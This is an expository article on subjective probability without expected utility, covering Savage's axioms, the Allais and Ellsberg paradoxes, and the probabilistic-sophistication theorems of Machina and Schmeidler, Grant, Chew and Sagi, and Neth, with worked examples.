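# Preferences over Acts without Expected Utility: Probabilistic Sophistication, Invariant Biseparable Preferences and General Outcomes

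## Acts, lotteries and Savage's theorem

Decision theory under uncertainty studies how people rank, or ought to rank, actions whose results depend on facts they do not know. Its standard model is subjective expected utility. In this model, a person assigns a probability to each way the world might turn out and a number, called a utility, to each result, and prefers the action with the higher probability-weighted average of utility. The probabilities are subjective because they measure the person's own degrees of belief.

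Such beliefs are hard to infer from behaviour because whether someone accepts a bet depends both on how likely they think the event is and on how much they want the prize. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, traces the attempts to separate the two. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti derived probability with the help of extra assumptions about utility, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utility by taking probabilities as given. Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, then derived both at once from a person's preferences between actions alone, by imposing a handful of axioms on them.

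Savage's axioms also imply expected utility, but many thoughtful people make choices that do not fit it. Later theorists have therefore tried to give up expected utility while keeping either the probability or the utility that Savage derived.

### States, outcomes and acts

Savage starts with a set S of states of the world. A state describes everything relevant to the decision, so exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states. An outcome (Savage's word is "consequence") is anything that may happen to the decision maker, such as gaining money, falling ill or winning the good opinion of friends. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

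Savage illustrates acts with a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must either use or waste a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook has three acts to choose from.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
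| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg ruins the other five, the table has too few states. The cook can fix this by splitting each column in two according to the answer. Similarly, Savage treats a whole plan for a sequence of decisions, including what to do if breakfast fails, as a single act.

A constant act gives the same outcome in every state. Preferences over outcomes are defined as preferences over constant acts, so preferring x to y means preferring the act that always gives x to the act that always gives y. f ≿ g means that the person likes act f at least as much as act g, f ≻ g denotes strict preference, and f ∼ g denotes indifference. The act fEh agrees with f on the event E and with h everywhere else. The act xEy therefore gives outcome x if E occurs and y otherwise, and it is called a bet on E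 when x ≻ y. A certainty equivalent of an act is an outcome that, received for sure, is indifferent to that act. Some acts may have no certainty equivalent. For example, a cook who cares only about the six outcomes in the table may find none of them exactly as good as using the saucer.

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. An act yields a lottery only once there is a probability on the states, and the lottery does not show which outcome occurs in which state. Suppose a farmer thinks a wet and a dry summer equally likely. A field of barley gives ten sacks if the summer is wet and two if it is dry, and a field of wheat gives two if wet and ten if dry. Both crops yield the same lottery, with a one-half chance of ten sacks and a one-half chance of two. But suppose the farmer already has another field of barley. Adding barley makes the total twenty sacks or four, while adding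 wheat makes it twelve for certain, because wheat does well when barley does badly.

Some theories depend on how the outcomes of two acts vary together across states. *Disappointment concordance and duet expectiles* (Bellini, Mao and colleagues, 2024) builds one on a person who faces the sum of two acts and dislikes having both disappoint at once. That dislike cannot be stated in terms of the two lotteries taken separately.

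### The axioms

The table gives the first six of Savage's numbered axioms, which he called postulates, in symbols for simple acts (acts that take finitely many outcomes). An event E is null if what happens on it never matters to the person's choices, that is, if fEh ∼ gEh for all f, g and h.

| Axiom | Statement |
|---|---|
| P1 | ≿ is complete and transitive |
| P2 | fEh ≿ gEh ⇔ fEh′ ≿ gEh′ |
| P3 | if E is not null, x ≿ y ⇔ xEh ≿ yEh |
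| P4 | if x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then xAy ≿ xBy ⇔ x′Ay′ ≿ x′By′ |
| P5 | x ≻ y for some x and y |
| P6 | if f ≻ g, then for every outcome x some finite partition E₁, …, Eₙ of S has xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg for every i |

P1 requires that the person can compare any two acts and that these comparisons are transitive. Savage considered allowing some pairs of acts to be incomparable but guessed that this would be a blind alley. His interest was mostly normative, and he saw the main use of the axioms as "to police my own decisions for consistency".

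P2 is the sure-thing principle. If two acts agree outside E, the part h that they share there can be replaced by any other shared part h′ without changing their ranking. Savage introduced the idea with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the coming election, would also buy if the Democrat won, and so buys without waiting for the result. The story is looser than P2, and Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage also used it to motivate P3. They prove that, given P1, each of the two axioms is equivalent to a dominance condition. The condition for P2 is that if replacing g by f on any single cell of a partition never makes matters worse, whatever is held fixed elsewhere, then f is at least as good as g. P2 implies this condition because g can be turned into f one cell at a time, and under P2 the earlier replacements do not affect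 whether the next one makes matters worse.

Under P3, an outcome that is better overall is also better on any event that matters. Savage considered an apparent counterexample. Before a picnic, someone who can afford only one of the two prefers a bathing suit to a tennis racket, but would reverse the preference on learning that there will be no water nearby. Savage answers that the outcomes are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a dry field with the wrong equipment, rather than owning a bathing suit. So P3 is partly a rule about how to describe outcomes. But with outcomes described this way, the constant act "a swim with friends, whatever happens" must give a swim even in states where there is nowhere to swim. There is disagreement about whether preferences over such acts mean anything.

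P4 separates belief from taste. Someone who would rather bet on the brown egg being good than on the white one when the prize is a dollar should make the same choice when the prize is a penny. Savage admits that people may not bother to think carefully for a penny, but he deliberately assumes that thinking takes no effort. P5 excludes anyone who is indifferent among all outcomes.

P6 rules out outcomes so good or so bad that they outweigh everything else however unlikely they are. It also requires the states to be finely divisible. Savage defended this second requirement by imagining a coin. Someone who would rather bet on C than on B should be able to choose a coin and toss it enough times that they would still rather bet on C if any one particular sequence of heads and tails were added to B.

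P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many outcomes. Roughly, if f is at least as good as every outcome that g might give, then f is at least as good as g, and likewise in the other direction. Lorenz Hartmann proved in 2020 that P3 is redundant when such acts are included. P3 is still needed if all acts are simple.

### From bets to expected utility

The theorem states that P1 to P6 hold exactly when there are a probability P on events and a utility u on outcomes such that the person ranks every act (x₁ on E₁, …, xₙ on Eₙ) by

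P(E₁)u(x₁) + … + P(Eₙ)u(xₙ),

where P can split any event into parts of whatever smaller probability one names. P is unique. The utility is cardinal, meaning that it is unique up to a change of origin and unit, so that ratios of utility differences have meaning.

Suppose the cook's utilities are 1 for a six-egg omelet, or 0.95 if there is also a saucer to wash; 0.8 for a five-egg omelet, or 0.78 if a good egg was wasted and 0.75 if there is a saucer to wash; and 0 for no omelet. If the cook gives the sixth egg a 0.9 chance of being good, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9, breaking it into the saucer 0.93 and throwing it away about 0.78. The saucer is best when the chance is between roughly 0.23 and 0.94. Because the utilities are cardinal, it is also meaningful to say that the gain from no omelet to a five-egg omelet is four times the gain from five eggs to six.

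Savage's proof is long. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) gives a shorter one that shows more clearly how choices determine probabilities and utilities.

Savage's theorem derives probability from preferences over bets. Event A is at least as likely as event B if the person weakly prefers receiving the prize x on A to receiving it on B, that is, if xAy ≿ xBy for some x ≻ y. By P4, the choice of prizes makes no difference. If an event C overlaps neither A nor B, both bets pay y on C, so by P2 changing that payoff to x in both bets preserves the preference between them. The bets are then on A-or-C and B-or-C, so A is at least as likely as B exactly when A-or-C is at least as likely as B-or-C. This ordering of events is only a comparative probability, but it already has the property that an additive probability requires.

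To assign numerical probabilities, we choose a small event A and divide S into n events, each exactly as likely as A, plus a remainder less likely than A. P6 ensures that such a division exists and that n is finite. We then compare these pieces with an event E. If n = 1,000, and 437 pieces together are less likely than E but 438 are not, then P(E) lies between 437/1,001 and 438/1,000. As we choose smaller and smaller events for A, the two bounds converge to P(E).

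To define utility next, fix a good outcome M and a bad one m, and set u(M) = 1 and u(m) = 0. For an outcome x in between, find an event such that the person is indifferent between x for sure and a bet that gives M if the event occurs and m otherwise. Then u(x) is the probability of that event. For example, if M is a six-egg omelet, m is no omelet, and the person finds a five-egg omelet for sure as good as a 0.8 chance of M and a 0.2 chance of m, the five-egg omelet has utility 0.8.

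The same exchange works inside any event. If an act gives x on E, then E has a part such that the person is indifferent to replacing x by M on that part and by m on the rest of E. By P2, whether a part works does not depend on what the act gives outside E. The part's probability is always a fraction u(x) of the probability of E. To see why, suppose S is cut into many equally likely pieces and the exchange is made on each in turn. The parts that get M are equally likely, because the pieces are. Together the exchanges turn the constant act x into a bet on M with probability u(x), so each part must have a fraction u(x) of its piece's probability.

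The outcomes of any act can be exchanged one event at a time. The exchange on E₁ contributes P(E₁)u(x₁) to the probability of M, the exchange on E₂ contributes P(E₂)u(x₂), and so on. The person ends up with a bet that gives M with probability equal to the sum displayed above, and m otherwise. Any two acts therefore reduce to two bets on the same pair of outcomes, and the better bet is the one with the higher probability of M, so the person ranks acts by expected utility. For outcomes better than M or worse than m, the same argument applies with a wider pair, and uniqueness makes the scales agree.

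Savage's theorem uses P2 in two ways. Applied to bets, which involve just two outcomes, P2 makes likelihoods additive, which gives P. Applied to acts with many outcomes, it makes each event contribute to the total independently of the others, which gives the expected-utility form. Because Savage assumed P2 for all acts, his theorem does not give either result without the other.

Savage's proof includes an intermediate step that Abdellaoui and Wakker bypass. After obtaining P, Savage proves that the decision maker is indifferent between any two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so only lotteries matter. He then shows that the ranking of lotteries satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility. A theory could stop at the intermediate step, before expected utility.

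The theorem puts no restriction on outcomes beyond P5. They can be omelets, and there can be as few as two. But P6 requires infinitely many states, so the cook's two-state table satisfies it only after one adds something like an endless supply of coin tosses. Abdellaoui and Wakker weaken P6 enough to admit some finite state spaces, but only if the person distinguishes just two levels of outcome. Other theories require a rich set of outcomes instead of a rich set of states, and which requirement is more reasonable remains contested.

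### Allais: probabilities without expected utility

Savage discussed an example by the French economist Maurice Allais that consists of two choices between gambles. In each gamble, a ticket drawn at random from a hundred numbered tickets determines the prize, in thousands of dollars.

| Act | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 0 | 2,500 | 500 |
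| 3 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

Many people prefer act 1 to act 2 because they value a sure fortune more than a 10% chance of a larger one that comes with a small risk of nothing. Many of the same people prefer act 4 to act 3 because the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize in act 4 is five times as large. No utility function fits both choices, since the preference for act 1 requires 0.11u(500) > 0.1u(2,500) + 0.01u(0) and the preference for act 4 requires the reverse inequality. Together the two preferences violate P2, because acts 1 and 2 agree on tickets 12 to 100, as do acts 3 and 4, and on the first eleven tickets act 1 matches act 3 and act 2 matches act 4.

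Savage at first had these preferences himself. After seeing the tickets laid out, he reversed his preference for act 4 and described the change as correcting an error. He compared the error to that of a car buyer who finds the price of a radio trifling beside the price of the car, then realises that he would never pay it for a car he already owned. The argument persuades anyone who grants that the 89 shared tickets are irrelevant. But someone who says that winning nothing hurts more when 99 tickets out of a hundred would have brought a fortune has a reason to take those 89 tickets into account. Savage accepted that a person who still has such preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle.

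These choices are consistent with the chooser giving every ticket a chance of exactly one in a hundred. Suppose the chooser assigns 0, 500 and 2,500 the utilities 0, 0.8 and 1, and weights each gain in utility by the squared chance of getting at least that prize. An act is then worth 0.8 times the squared chance of getting at least 500 plus 0.2 times the squared chance of getting 2,500. Acts 1 to 4 come out at 0.8, about 0.786, 0.0097 and 0.01, which is the Allais pattern. Raising the chance of a better prize always raises an act's value, but that value is not the probability-weighted average of the utilities.

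### Ellsberg: choices that no probability fits

Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, devised examples that challenge Savage's theory more seriously. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet on its color pays 1 or 0.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| on red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| on black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
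| on red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 |

People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black-or-yellow to a bet on red-or-yellow. Both times they choose the bet with known chances, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black-or-yellow. If these choices were based on a probability P, the first preference would mean P(red) > P(black). The second would mean P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and hence P(black) > P(red).

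All four bets have the same two prizes, so changing the utility function or dropping expected utility cannot reconcile the choices with a probability, as long as the person prefers a higher chance of the better prize. The person prefers betting on red to betting on black, but adding yellow to both bets reverses the preference. P2 rules out this reversal when it is used to derive a comparative probability from preferences over bets. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that one cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even qualitative ones, but described the behaviour as deliberate and orderly. Formenti defends it as rational, at least when the stakes are high enough. Uncertainty about events with no known probability is usually called ambiguity.

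A simple rule reproduces the pattern with an ordinary utility function. The person considers every composition of the urn with between 10 and 50 black balls and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, the bet on red is worth 1/3, black 1/9, black-or-yellow 2/3 and red-or-yellow 4/9. If the set also included urns with no black balls, the bet on black would be worth 0, and the rule would violate P3 as well as P2.

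### Keep the probability, or keep the utility

The Allais chooser ranks bets in an orderly way, and conflicts with Savage's proof only when acts have three outcomes and the proof begins to exchange them. One can therefore keep the part of P2 that produces P and discard the rest. Machina and Schmeidler (1992) did this in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, deriving a subjective probability without assuming or implying expected utility. In the resulting theories, called probabilistically sophisticated, the person ranks acts by the lotteries they induce and may rank the lotteries in many ways. Baccelli and Hartmann note that such preferences still satisfy P3 but not P2 when they depart from expected utility.

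No single probability P represents the Ellsberg chooser's beliefs, but the chooser can still have a cardinal utility and combine utilities across states by some rule other than averaging under one probability. Savage's way of measuring utility is then unavailable, because it infers u(x) from the probability of an event, so utility has to be inferred from the bets themselves. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) relies on a method that does this for a wide class of preferences, using only betting behaviour to identify an outcome whose utility is halfway between those of two others. The method needs a continuum of outcomes rather than Savage's continuum of events.

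## Keeping probability without expected utility

Kopylov (2003) notes that every event in Allais's example has an explicit numerical probability. But Savage's theorem assigns no probabilities to someone who makes the Allais choices, because it covers only people who satisfy P2. Machina and Schmeidler thought that a definition of subjective probability should not have this gap. In their view, the purpose of deriving probability from choice is to separate what people believe about events from how they feel about risk. The classical derivations had all relied on P2 or on its counterpart for lotteries, the independence axiom. Independence says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery leaves their ranking unchanged. Either axiom commits the person to expected utility, so each derivation assumed a theory of choice under risk in order to define belief.

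According to the objection, as Epstein and Zhang (2000) summarise it in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, Savage's axioms deliver "too much", because relying on probabilities is more basic than combining them by any particular formula.

A method of measuring belief that presupposes expected utility can also give wrong answers. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) reconstructs Frank Ramsey's method, in which we first learn a person's utilities and then look for an outcome m that the person finds exactly as good as the bet xEy. Under expected utility, the probability of E must be (u(m) − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)). The Allais chooser described earlier weights each gain in utility by the squared chance of getting it. If x has utility 1 and y has utility 0, this chooser values a bet on heads with a fair coin at 0.25, and a bet on tails the same.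 Ramsey's formula therefore gives heads and tails probabilities of 1/4 each, which sum to only 1/2. These probabilities are too low because the chooser's caution lowers the value of both bets. Asking which of two events the chooser would rather bet on avoids this mistake, because the chooser is indifferent between heads and tails and prefers a bet on 51 tickets to a bet on 50.

Neth adds that if we can find people's probabilities only when they already maximise expected utility, decision theory has no useful advice to give. Telling those people to maximise it would be pointless, and we could not tell anyone else what maximising it would involve.

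### What probabilistic sophistication requires

Let P be a probability on events, and write P(f ≿ x) for the probability that act f gives an outcome at least as good as x. Act f stochastically dominates act g (economists add "first-order") if P(f ≿ x) ≥ P(g ≿ x) for every outcome x, and does so strictly if the inequality is strict for some x. Sarin and Wakker (2000), in *Cumulative dominance and probabilistic sophistication*, define a person as probabilistically sophisticated if there is a P such that

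1. the person's ranking of acts depends only on the lotteries that the acts induce under P, and
2. the person strictly prefers f to g whenever f strictly dominates g.

The outcomes need not be amounts of money, because the person's own ranking of constant acts determines which outcomes count as better. Machina and Schmeidler's version also requires a function W that assigns each lottery a number, so that f ≿ g exactly when W(lottery of f) ≥ W(lottery of g). W must change continuously as one lottery gradually turns into another. Expected utility is the case in which W averages utilities. The Allais chooser's squared-chance rule is a different W that also respects dominance.

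Dominance leaves most choices open. Suppose the cook gives the sixth egg a 0.9 chance of being good. Breaking it into the bowl gives the best chance of a six-egg omelet with no saucer to wash, but risks losing all the eggs. Breaking it into a saucer gives a 0.9 chance of a six-egg omelet, but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing it away guarantees a five-egg omelet and no saucer to wash. None of the three acts dominates another, so a probabilistically sophisticated cook may choose any of them.

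### From P4 to P4*

Savage's P4 makes the ranking of bets independent of the prizes. A probability that agrees with this ranking is enough for probabilistic sophistication if there are only two outcomes. It is not enough with three or more, as Sarin and Wakker recall from the 1992 article.

An example shows why. Suppose the prizes are 0, 1 and 2 dollars, and the states are divided into three events, A, B and C, that are equally likely under P and can each be divided further into events of smaller positive probability. Someone values an act at its expected prize plus the product of three probabilities, which are the probability that A occurs and the act pays 2, the probability that it pays 1, and the probability that it pays 0. The product is zero for any act with only two prizes, so this person ranks every bet by P and satisfies P4. But the act that pays 2 on A, 1 on B and 0 on C is worth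 1 + 1/27, and exchanging the prizes on A and B lowers its value to 1. The two acts induce the same lottery, but the person is not indifferent between them.

P4* is the axiom that excludes this. Write xAyBh for the act that gives x on A, y on B and whatever h gives elsewhere. P4* requires that for all disjoint events A and B, all outcomes x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, and all acts h and h′,

xAyBh ≿ yAxBh ⇔ x′Ay′Bh′ ≿ y′Ax′Bh′.

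In words, if someone would rather have the better of two outcomes on A than on B, this must hold for any two outcomes and whatever happens outside A and B. The person with the bonus violates this condition, because they want the 2 on A when C pays 0 but do not care whether it falls on A or B when C pays 1.

P4 is the special case of P4* in which the act pays the worse prize outside both events. (If the events overlap, the overlap pays the better prize either way, and only the parts outside it matter.) P2 and P4 together imply P4*, because we can use P2 to replace h with the worse prize, P4 to change the prizes, and P2 again to put in h′. P4* is therefore weaker than Savage's pair of axioms. It does not cover comparisons in which one act pays a middling prize on both A and B while the other pays a high prize on one and a low prize on the other. P2 restricts attitudes to risk through these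 comparisons.

### The theorem and its proof

Machina and Schmeidler proved, without assuming P2, that P1, P3, P4*, P5 and P6 hold exactly when the person is probabilistically sophisticated, with a W of the kind just described and, as in Savage's theorem, a unique and finely divisible P.

The proof begins, like Savage's, by inferring the relative likelihood of events from choices between bets. P1 makes these comparisons complete and transitive, and P3 ranks every event between the impossible one and the certain one. Savage then needed P2 to show that adding an event C, disjoint from A and B, to both preserves their order. P4* also implies this. Whether the choice is between bets on A and B or between bets on A-or-C and B-or-C, the decision is where to put the better prize, on A or on B. The two choices differ only in what C pays, which is the worse prize in the first and the better prize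 in the second.

P6 then yields the numbers. Savage's construction of them never mentions an act with more than two outcomes, so it carries over unchanged.

The next step requires P4*. Suppose A and B are disjoint and P(A) = P(B). The person is indifferent between betting on A and betting on B, and P4*, applied in both directions, extends that indifference to every pair of outcomes and every h. So we can exchange the outcomes on any two disjoint, equally likely events without changing how good the act is. Now suppose f and g are simple acts with the same lottery. For any outcome x, the event on which f but not g gives x is as likely as the event on which g but not f gives x. We can divide these two events into pieces, matched in equally likely pairs, with f constant on each piece, and exchange f's outcomes pair by pair. The altered f then gives x exactly where g does. Repeating this for the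 other outcomes, without changing the states already settled, turns f into g after finitely many exchanges. The person is indifferent at every exchange, so f ∼ g.

Stochastic dominance follows from P3. Neth quotes two lotteries that can illustrate how. One gives a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The other gives a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. Since only the lotteries matter, we can realise both with the same hundred tickets, arranged from worst prize to best.

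| Act | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–10 | Tickets 11–15 | Tickets 16–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 12 | 14 | 96 | 96 |
| g | 12 | 12 | 90 | 96 |

f is at least as good as g on every ticket and better on some, so we can turn g into f by improving it on one event at a time, and by P3 each improvement gives a preferred act. The same argument applies whenever one lottery dominates another, because their outcomes can be matched ticket by ticket in this way.

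Sarin and Wakker reach the same conclusion by a shorter route. They keep P2 for bets only, which is enough to derive P, and replace P4* with an axiom called cumulative dominance. If, for every x, the person weakly prefers betting that f gives x or better to betting that g does, then the person must weakly prefer f to g. If any of those preferences between bets is strict, the preference for f must be strict too. They anticipate the objection that this condition is very close to the result they want to derive, and reply that axioms should be easy to understand and to test. The reply is fair as far as testing goes, but P4* explains more because it isolates the assumption about belief, which is that the relative likelihood of two events does not depend on what is at stake elsewhere.

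Others have also used the theorem to restate results about belief without assuming expected utility. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, use the version Machina and Schmeidler published in 1995, in which acts yield objective lotteries. They show that a person who discovers a new possible outcome can keep the old relative probabilities without maximising expected utility.

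The uniqueness of P depends on a convention. Suppose someone finds two states equally likely and ranks acts by ½u(x) + ½u(y), where x and y are what the act pays in each state. This sum equals ⅔ · ¾u(x) + ⅓ · (3/2)u(y), so an observer could also say that this person gives the first state a probability of 2/3 and cares about every outcome less if that state occurs. Both descriptions fit every choice between acts. In *A Parsimonious Theory of Subjective Probability*, Chew, Sagi and Wang (2021) settle the matter by defining events as equally probable exactly when the person is willing to exchange the outcomes on them, which selects ½ and ½. The definition is sensible, but anyone who thinks of probability as a state of mind may still ask whether it gives the right probabilities.

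### Why Ellsberg's choices fail and Allais's do not

In Ellsberg's urn, let A be the event that the ball is red and B the event that it is black. In both pairs of bets, the decision maker chooses between a prize of 1 on A and 0 on B, or the reverse.

| Yellow pays | 1 on red, 0 on black | 0 on red, 1 on black | Common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bet on red | bet on black | 1 on red |
| 1 | bet on red or yellow | bet on black or yellow | 1 on black |

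Both rows swap the same outcomes between the same events and differ only in the payoff on yellow. The preference still reverses, which P4* forbids. The choices are nevertheless consistent with P4. The lowest-expected-utility rule that reproduced them earlier gives each event the same weight whatever the prizes are, so its ranking of bets satisfies P4. Epstein and Zhang use this kind of reversal to define ambiguous events, and derive probabilities only for the other events.

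Allais's choices involve no such reversal. On tickets 1 to 11, act 1 always pays 500, while act 2 pays nothing on ticket 1 and 2,500 on the other ten. Swapping two outcomes in one act does not produce the other, and the same is true of acts 3 and 4, so P4* does not apply to either pair.

Stochastic dominance ensures that the chooser satisfies P4* everywhere. When x ≻ y, xAyBh and yAxBh give the same chance of getting z or better unless z lies above y and no higher than x. For those z, the chances differ only in that the first includes P(A) where the second includes P(B). If P(A) is larger, xAyBh strictly dominates, and if the two probabilities are equal, the lotteries coincide. The ranking therefore depends only on P(A) and P(B), so every probabilistically sophisticated person, including the Allais chooser, satisfies P4*.

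### Grant: probability without monotonicity

The definition also assumes P3, which makes a better outcome better on every event that matters. Epstein and Zhang point out that P3 is not about the use of probabilities. *Subjective Probability without Monotonicity* (Grant, 1995) gives an example of preferences that use probabilities but violate P3. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. If p is the chance that the first child gets the treat, she might value the arrangement at p(1 − p), which is 0 if either child is sure to get it and 1/4 for a fair coin.

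The mother clearly uses probabilities, and arrangements with the same p are equally good to her. Yet she violates P3, which requires that replacing an outcome with an equally good one on some event make no difference. Savage's method cannot find her beliefs, because it relies on bets that pay a strictly better outcome, and neither outcome is strictly better to her.

Grant replaces P3 with weaker conditions, and *Event Exchangeability* (Chew and Sagi, 2005) states both. Let E and E′ be disjoint non-null events, and suppose that getting x on both is strictly better than getting y on both, with outcomes elsewhere fixed. One condition requires that getting x on E and y on E′ also be strictly better than getting y on both. The other requires that it be strictly worse than getting x on both.

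The mother satisfies the former condition. If the second child would otherwise get the treat in every state, giving it to the first child on an event of probability 0.9 raises the mother's value from 0 to 0.09. Giving it to the first child on only a part of that event, with probability 0.5, raises her value to 0.25. She violates the latter condition, because the partial change is better than the full one. Either condition can replace P3 in Grant's theorems.

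In *Subjective Probability without Monotonicity*, Grant derives a unique probability and a complete ranking of lotteries without requiring that ranking to satisfy the independence axiom or monotonicity with respect to stochastic dominance. "Probabilistically sophisticated" is therefore broader here than in the 1992 article, since it requires only that the decision maker be indifferent between acts that induce the same lottery.

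### Chew and Sagi: exchangeable events

Grant's axioms still include a form of continuity and some monotonicity. Chew and Sagi (2006) drop both, and give two examples of preferences that the earlier theorems exclude for no good reason.

Suppose someone ranks lotteries over money by their average and, when two averages are equal, prefers the lottery with the smaller variance. This person prefers 5 for sure to an even chance of 10 or 0. But replacing the 5 with 0 on any event of positive probability, however small, lowers the average and reverses the preference, so P6 fails, though all of Savage's other axioms hold. No real-valued W can represent this ranking.

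The other example concerns baskets of two goods, say bread and wine. A person values a lottery over baskets at the expected value of (1 + bread)(1 + wine), minus half the average distance between the basket received and the average basket. Three loaves for sure are worth 4, and so are three bottles for sure. A 50-50 lottery between them is worth only about 2.94, because the person dislikes the variation. P3 fails because replacing one basket with an equally good one in half the states makes the person worse off. The preference is continuous, and the person always prefers more of both goods. Chew and Sagi note that the preference also violates Grant's conditions.

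Their own theory starts from the exchange in the middle of Machina and Schmeidler's proof. Two disjoint events E and E′ are exchangeable, written E ≈ E′, if the person is indifferent between xEyE′f and yExE′f for all outcomes x and y and all acts f. An event is at least as likely as another, disjoint one if it contains a part exchangeable with the other. This definition doesn't depend on which outcomes are better than others. The theory assumes that preferences are complete and transitive and that the person is not indifferent among all acts. It also needs three axioms.

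- Any sequence of disjoint events that matter, each exchangeable with the next, is finite.
- Of any two disjoint events, one contains a part exchangeable with the other.
- If E ≈ E′, and A is disjoint from both and matters, then no part of E′ is exchangeable with E-or-A.

These conditions hold exactly when there is a unique probability that represents the likelihood comparisons and gives two disjoint events equal probability if and only if they are exchangeable. The person is then indifferent between any two acts that give the same lottery.

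Most of the proof shows that the likelihood comparisons are transitive, which is not automatic. Suppose an act yields a on A, c on C, and b₁ and b₂ on the two parts of an event B, and that its value is a + c + (b₁ + b₂)/2 + a(b₁ − b₂)/4. Then A is exchangeable with B, and B with C, because the last term vanishes whenever the act yields a single outcome on B. But if b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, moving a prize of 1 from C to A raises the value from 1.5 to 1.75, so A and C are not exchangeable.

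The axioms exclude such cases because a failure of transitivity would produce an infinite sequence of disjoint events. Suppose E, E′ and E″ are disjoint, with E ≈ E′ and E′ ≈ E″, but E is larger than E″. Then a piece e₁ can be cut from E so that the rest is exchangeable with E″. Since E ≈ E′, E′ contains a piece e₂ exchangeable with e₁. Likewise, E″ contains a piece e₃ exchangeable with e₂, the rest of E contains a piece e₄ exchangeable with e₃, and so on. All these pieces are disjoint and all of them matter, which the first axiom forbids.

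Chew and Sagi drop continuity, monotonicity and any comparison of sure outcomes, and still recover a probability and a complete ranking of lotteries, though not necessarily a numerical W. Their axioms exclude the mother, however. With only two outcomes and her formula, every event is exchangeable with its complement. If E and E′ each have probability 0.4 and A has probability 0.2, then E ≈ E′ and E-or-A ≈ E′, which contradicts the third axiom. Chew and Sagi reply that this problem arises only because there are so few outcomes, and that it would probably disappear if it were also possible for neither child to get anything. They prove that Grant's axioms imply theirs when there is always some outcome good enough to improve an act on a given event and some outcome bad enough to worsen it. Adding P3 yields P4*, so P3 and enough continuity lead back to the 1992 theorem.

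If the states cannot be split, the second axiom requires all indivisible events to be equally likely, because an indivisible event has no smaller part to match with another event. Chew and colleagues remove this restriction for finite state spaces by comparing families of events instead of single events, but they show with a six-state example that a unique probability then no longer guarantees indifference between acts with the same lottery.

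| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (in 24ths) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| f | x | y | y | z | z | x |
| g | y | z | x | x | y | z |

Both acts give x with probability 8/24, y with 7/24 and z with 9/24. Starting from f, the only exchange of equally likely events that changes the act swaps s₃ and s₄, and the only one then available swaps them back. The chain of exchanges that proves indifference when events are divisible therefore never reaches g. This cannot happen with fewer than six states. With six or more, a further axiom is needed to make the two acts indifferent.

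### Neth: a probability and nothing more

Neth requires the least of the person, but obtains a more limited result. Nearly all of the conditions concern bets with one fixed pair of prizes x ≻ y.

| Condition | Content |
|---|---|
| Outcome Independence | the same as Savage's P4 |
| Non-Degeneracy | x ≻ y for some x and y |
| Restricted Ordering | comparisons among the bets xAy, for fixed x ≻ y, are complete and transitive |
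| Certain Prize | x ≿ xAy ≿ y |
| Alternative Prize | if C overlaps neither A nor B, then xAy ≿ xBy ⇔ x(A∪C)y ≿ x(B∪C)y |
| Event Richness | if xAy ≻ xBy, some finite partition E₁, …, Eₙ of S has xAy ≻ x(B∪Eᵢ)y for every i |

The first five axioms hold exactly when the comparisons of events are complete, transitive and additive, with the certain event more likely than the impossible one, as a probability requires. Adding Event Richness yields a unique P, by counting equally likely pieces as in Savage's proof. If a person violates any of the first five, no probability can represent their comparisons of events, so one cannot weaken these axioms further within this approach.

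Nothing here restricts acts with three or more outcomes. The person may find a career as a doctor and a career as a rock star incomparable, or may have no preference between two complicated investment portfolios even though every possible return is an amount of money. The person may also violate dominance. Neth cites a 1998 experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete in which most subjects preferred the dominated lottery, the second in the ticket table above. Such people are making a mistake, but it would be strange to conclude that they have no beliefs about the chances.

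Neth's theorem recovers the probability but no function W, and without W the probability predicts little. The person described earlier, who adds a bonus for getting 2 on A, satisfies all six conditions, and P makes A and B equally likely. But once there is a third prize, that person prefers to get the 2 on A. They could believe that A and B are equally likely and have an odd taste for A, or simple bets could fail to reveal everything they believe. Neth prefers to treat comparative judgments of likelihood as real states of mind that bets measure, and the numbers as a convenient way to describe them. On that view, a mismatch between bets and other choices is a fact about the person's decisions, not their beliefs. Savage defined belief by preference, so he would have less reason to favor bets over other choices as evidence of belief.

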